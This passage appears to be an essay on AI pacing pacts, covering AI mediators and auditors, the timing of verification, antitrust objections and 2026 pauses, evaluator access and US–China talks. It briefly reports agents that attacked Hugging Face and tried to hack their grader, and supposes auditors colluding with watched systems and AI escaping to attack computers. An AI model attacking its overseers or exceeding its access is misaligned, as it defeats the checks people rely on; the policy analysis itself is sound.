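For some questions, a simple program would do just as well. Suppose five companies' ideal joint pauses are 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 months, and each company likes a pause less the further it is from its ideal. If the program always picks the shortest ideal, no company gains by lying. The company that wants three months gets that, and the others could change the result only by making the pause even shorter. This works better than the wage pact's mediator because there is no payment to divide. But the most reluctant company sets the length for everyone. Picking the middle figure of six months would also give no company a reason to lie, but the two that wanted less might leave.

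Once the terms include exceptions, payments or access to chips, the companies have a reason to misstate what they want. They might also spy on one another by repeatedly asking the mediator whether a deal exists, so the mediator would have to limit the number of questions, like the auditor of the automation pact.

The mediator also can't tell whether a company has lied about how advanced its models are unless someone inspects them. And it might not be neutral, because the most capable models come from the companies in the dispute. OpenAI, for example, would hesitate to let Anthropic's Claude settle a dispute between the two companies. As with auditors, using several models would help only if they didn't share the same flaws.

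Another worry is that AI systems might attack the AI auditor that watches them. Amodei recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they also tried to hack into the system that graded them, which had a role similar to an auditor's. An auditor might also side with the systems it watches if it is a copy of one of them.

### The timing problem

AI that can broker and police a deal may not arrive before the danger the deal is meant to prevent. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. He feared that within 6–12 months, a swarm of badly behaved agents might be able to take over the internet.

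Slowing down doesn't automatically solve this problem, because it delays the helpful AI as well. Let *x* be the months of progress, at today's speed, before AI is good enough to audit a treaty, and *D* the months before AI becomes dangerous. After the auditor is ready, governments need another *y* months to test it and install it. If developers work at a fraction *s* of today's speed, the auditor is in place after x/s + y months and the danger arrives after D/s months. The auditor comes first if

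y < (D − x)/s

If x = 6, D = 12 and y = 9, then at full speed the auditor is in place after 15 months, three months too late. At half speed, it is in place after 21 months, three months before the dangerous AI arrives at month 24. But if the auditor has to be as capable as the dangerous AI, then x equals D, the right-hand side is zero, and no slowdown is long enough.

The outcome therefore depends on what the AI has to do. Today's AI is capable enough to draft terms and compare offers. Finding a training run that a hostile state has disguised with the help of its own best models might require more capable AI, and the state's models would keep improving. The appendices of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cover the mechanisms that governments would need early and whether highly capable AI would defeat verification.

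Governments can shorten *y* by preparing before the auditor exists. They can register chips, install meters and agree on inspectors' right of entry without advanced AI. They also need another way to get the first slowdown, since it has to start before the auditor is ready to police it. A rough pact with human inspectors could give them time to build better tools, provided that *x* is smaller than *D*.

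### Safety pact or cartel

An agreement to delay better products looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Soon after the four executives endorsed a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs allege harm to people who pay for the companies' products (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

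The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Companies may each decide on their own to slow down, and doing so at the same time isn't an agreement. If the court did find an agreement, the companies could not count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers, who had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it led to unsafe work.

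AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies can already do more together than the debate implies, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of legal protection and oversight. A debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law can distinguish a genuine safety agreement from a harmful one.

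The critics have a point. A slowdown could make money for the companies even if it did nothing for safety, because they could spend less on training and charge more for existing models. As with the two video platforms, we could not tell from the companies' gains whether the pact was good for anyone else. Sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour should be easier to defend than agreeing on release dates or prices.

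A secret AI mediator would make the legal problem worse, because it would let rivals coordinate while deleting the evidence. Encrypted logs like the auditor's would preserve that evidence, although the companies might then be less frank. If a government set the speed limit itself, the companies would not need an agreement with one another. They would still lobby over the limit, but outsiders could take part in that process.

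### Restraint and inspection in 2026

Developers showed some restraint in 2026, though mostly one company at a time. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this second pause and the tighter controls that followed. Neither pause required a rival to do anything. A company may well stop to fix its own systems even in a race, because it suffers much of the harm from its own accidents.

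Anthropic and OpenAI also give outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

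Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators may use AI tools, but the arrangement depends on people who can enter the building and have the right to publish what they find. METR now works inside two rival companies and is the closest thing the race has to a common auditor, but the companies do not yet have a joint limit for it to audit.

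Amodei argues that one company's good example can also spread without a pact, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which makes others race faster too. Another limit is that recruits can reward only what they can see, such as a published risk report, which may be weak evidence of how safe a model is.

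On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord asks for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, which could make inspection more common, but it gives companies no way to penalise one that ignores it.

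| Step in 2026 | Who accepted limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | One company | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluators | One company | People from METR |
| OpenAI's assessors | One company | Four outside organisations |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Outside evaluators and company boards |
| US–China AI dialogue | Neither government | Nobody |

The two governments have agreed mostly to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would share testing methods,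 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel could prevent misunderstandings. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American computers, both governments would want Washington to know that it was an accident. This resembles the hospitals' problem, which a phone call may be enough to solve. But each government would also be tempted to hide an embarrassing incident. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

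At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China just before the meeting. Until the two governments say what the guardrails forbid, inspectors can't check compliance as they could under a treaty limiting chips, where they could start by counting them.
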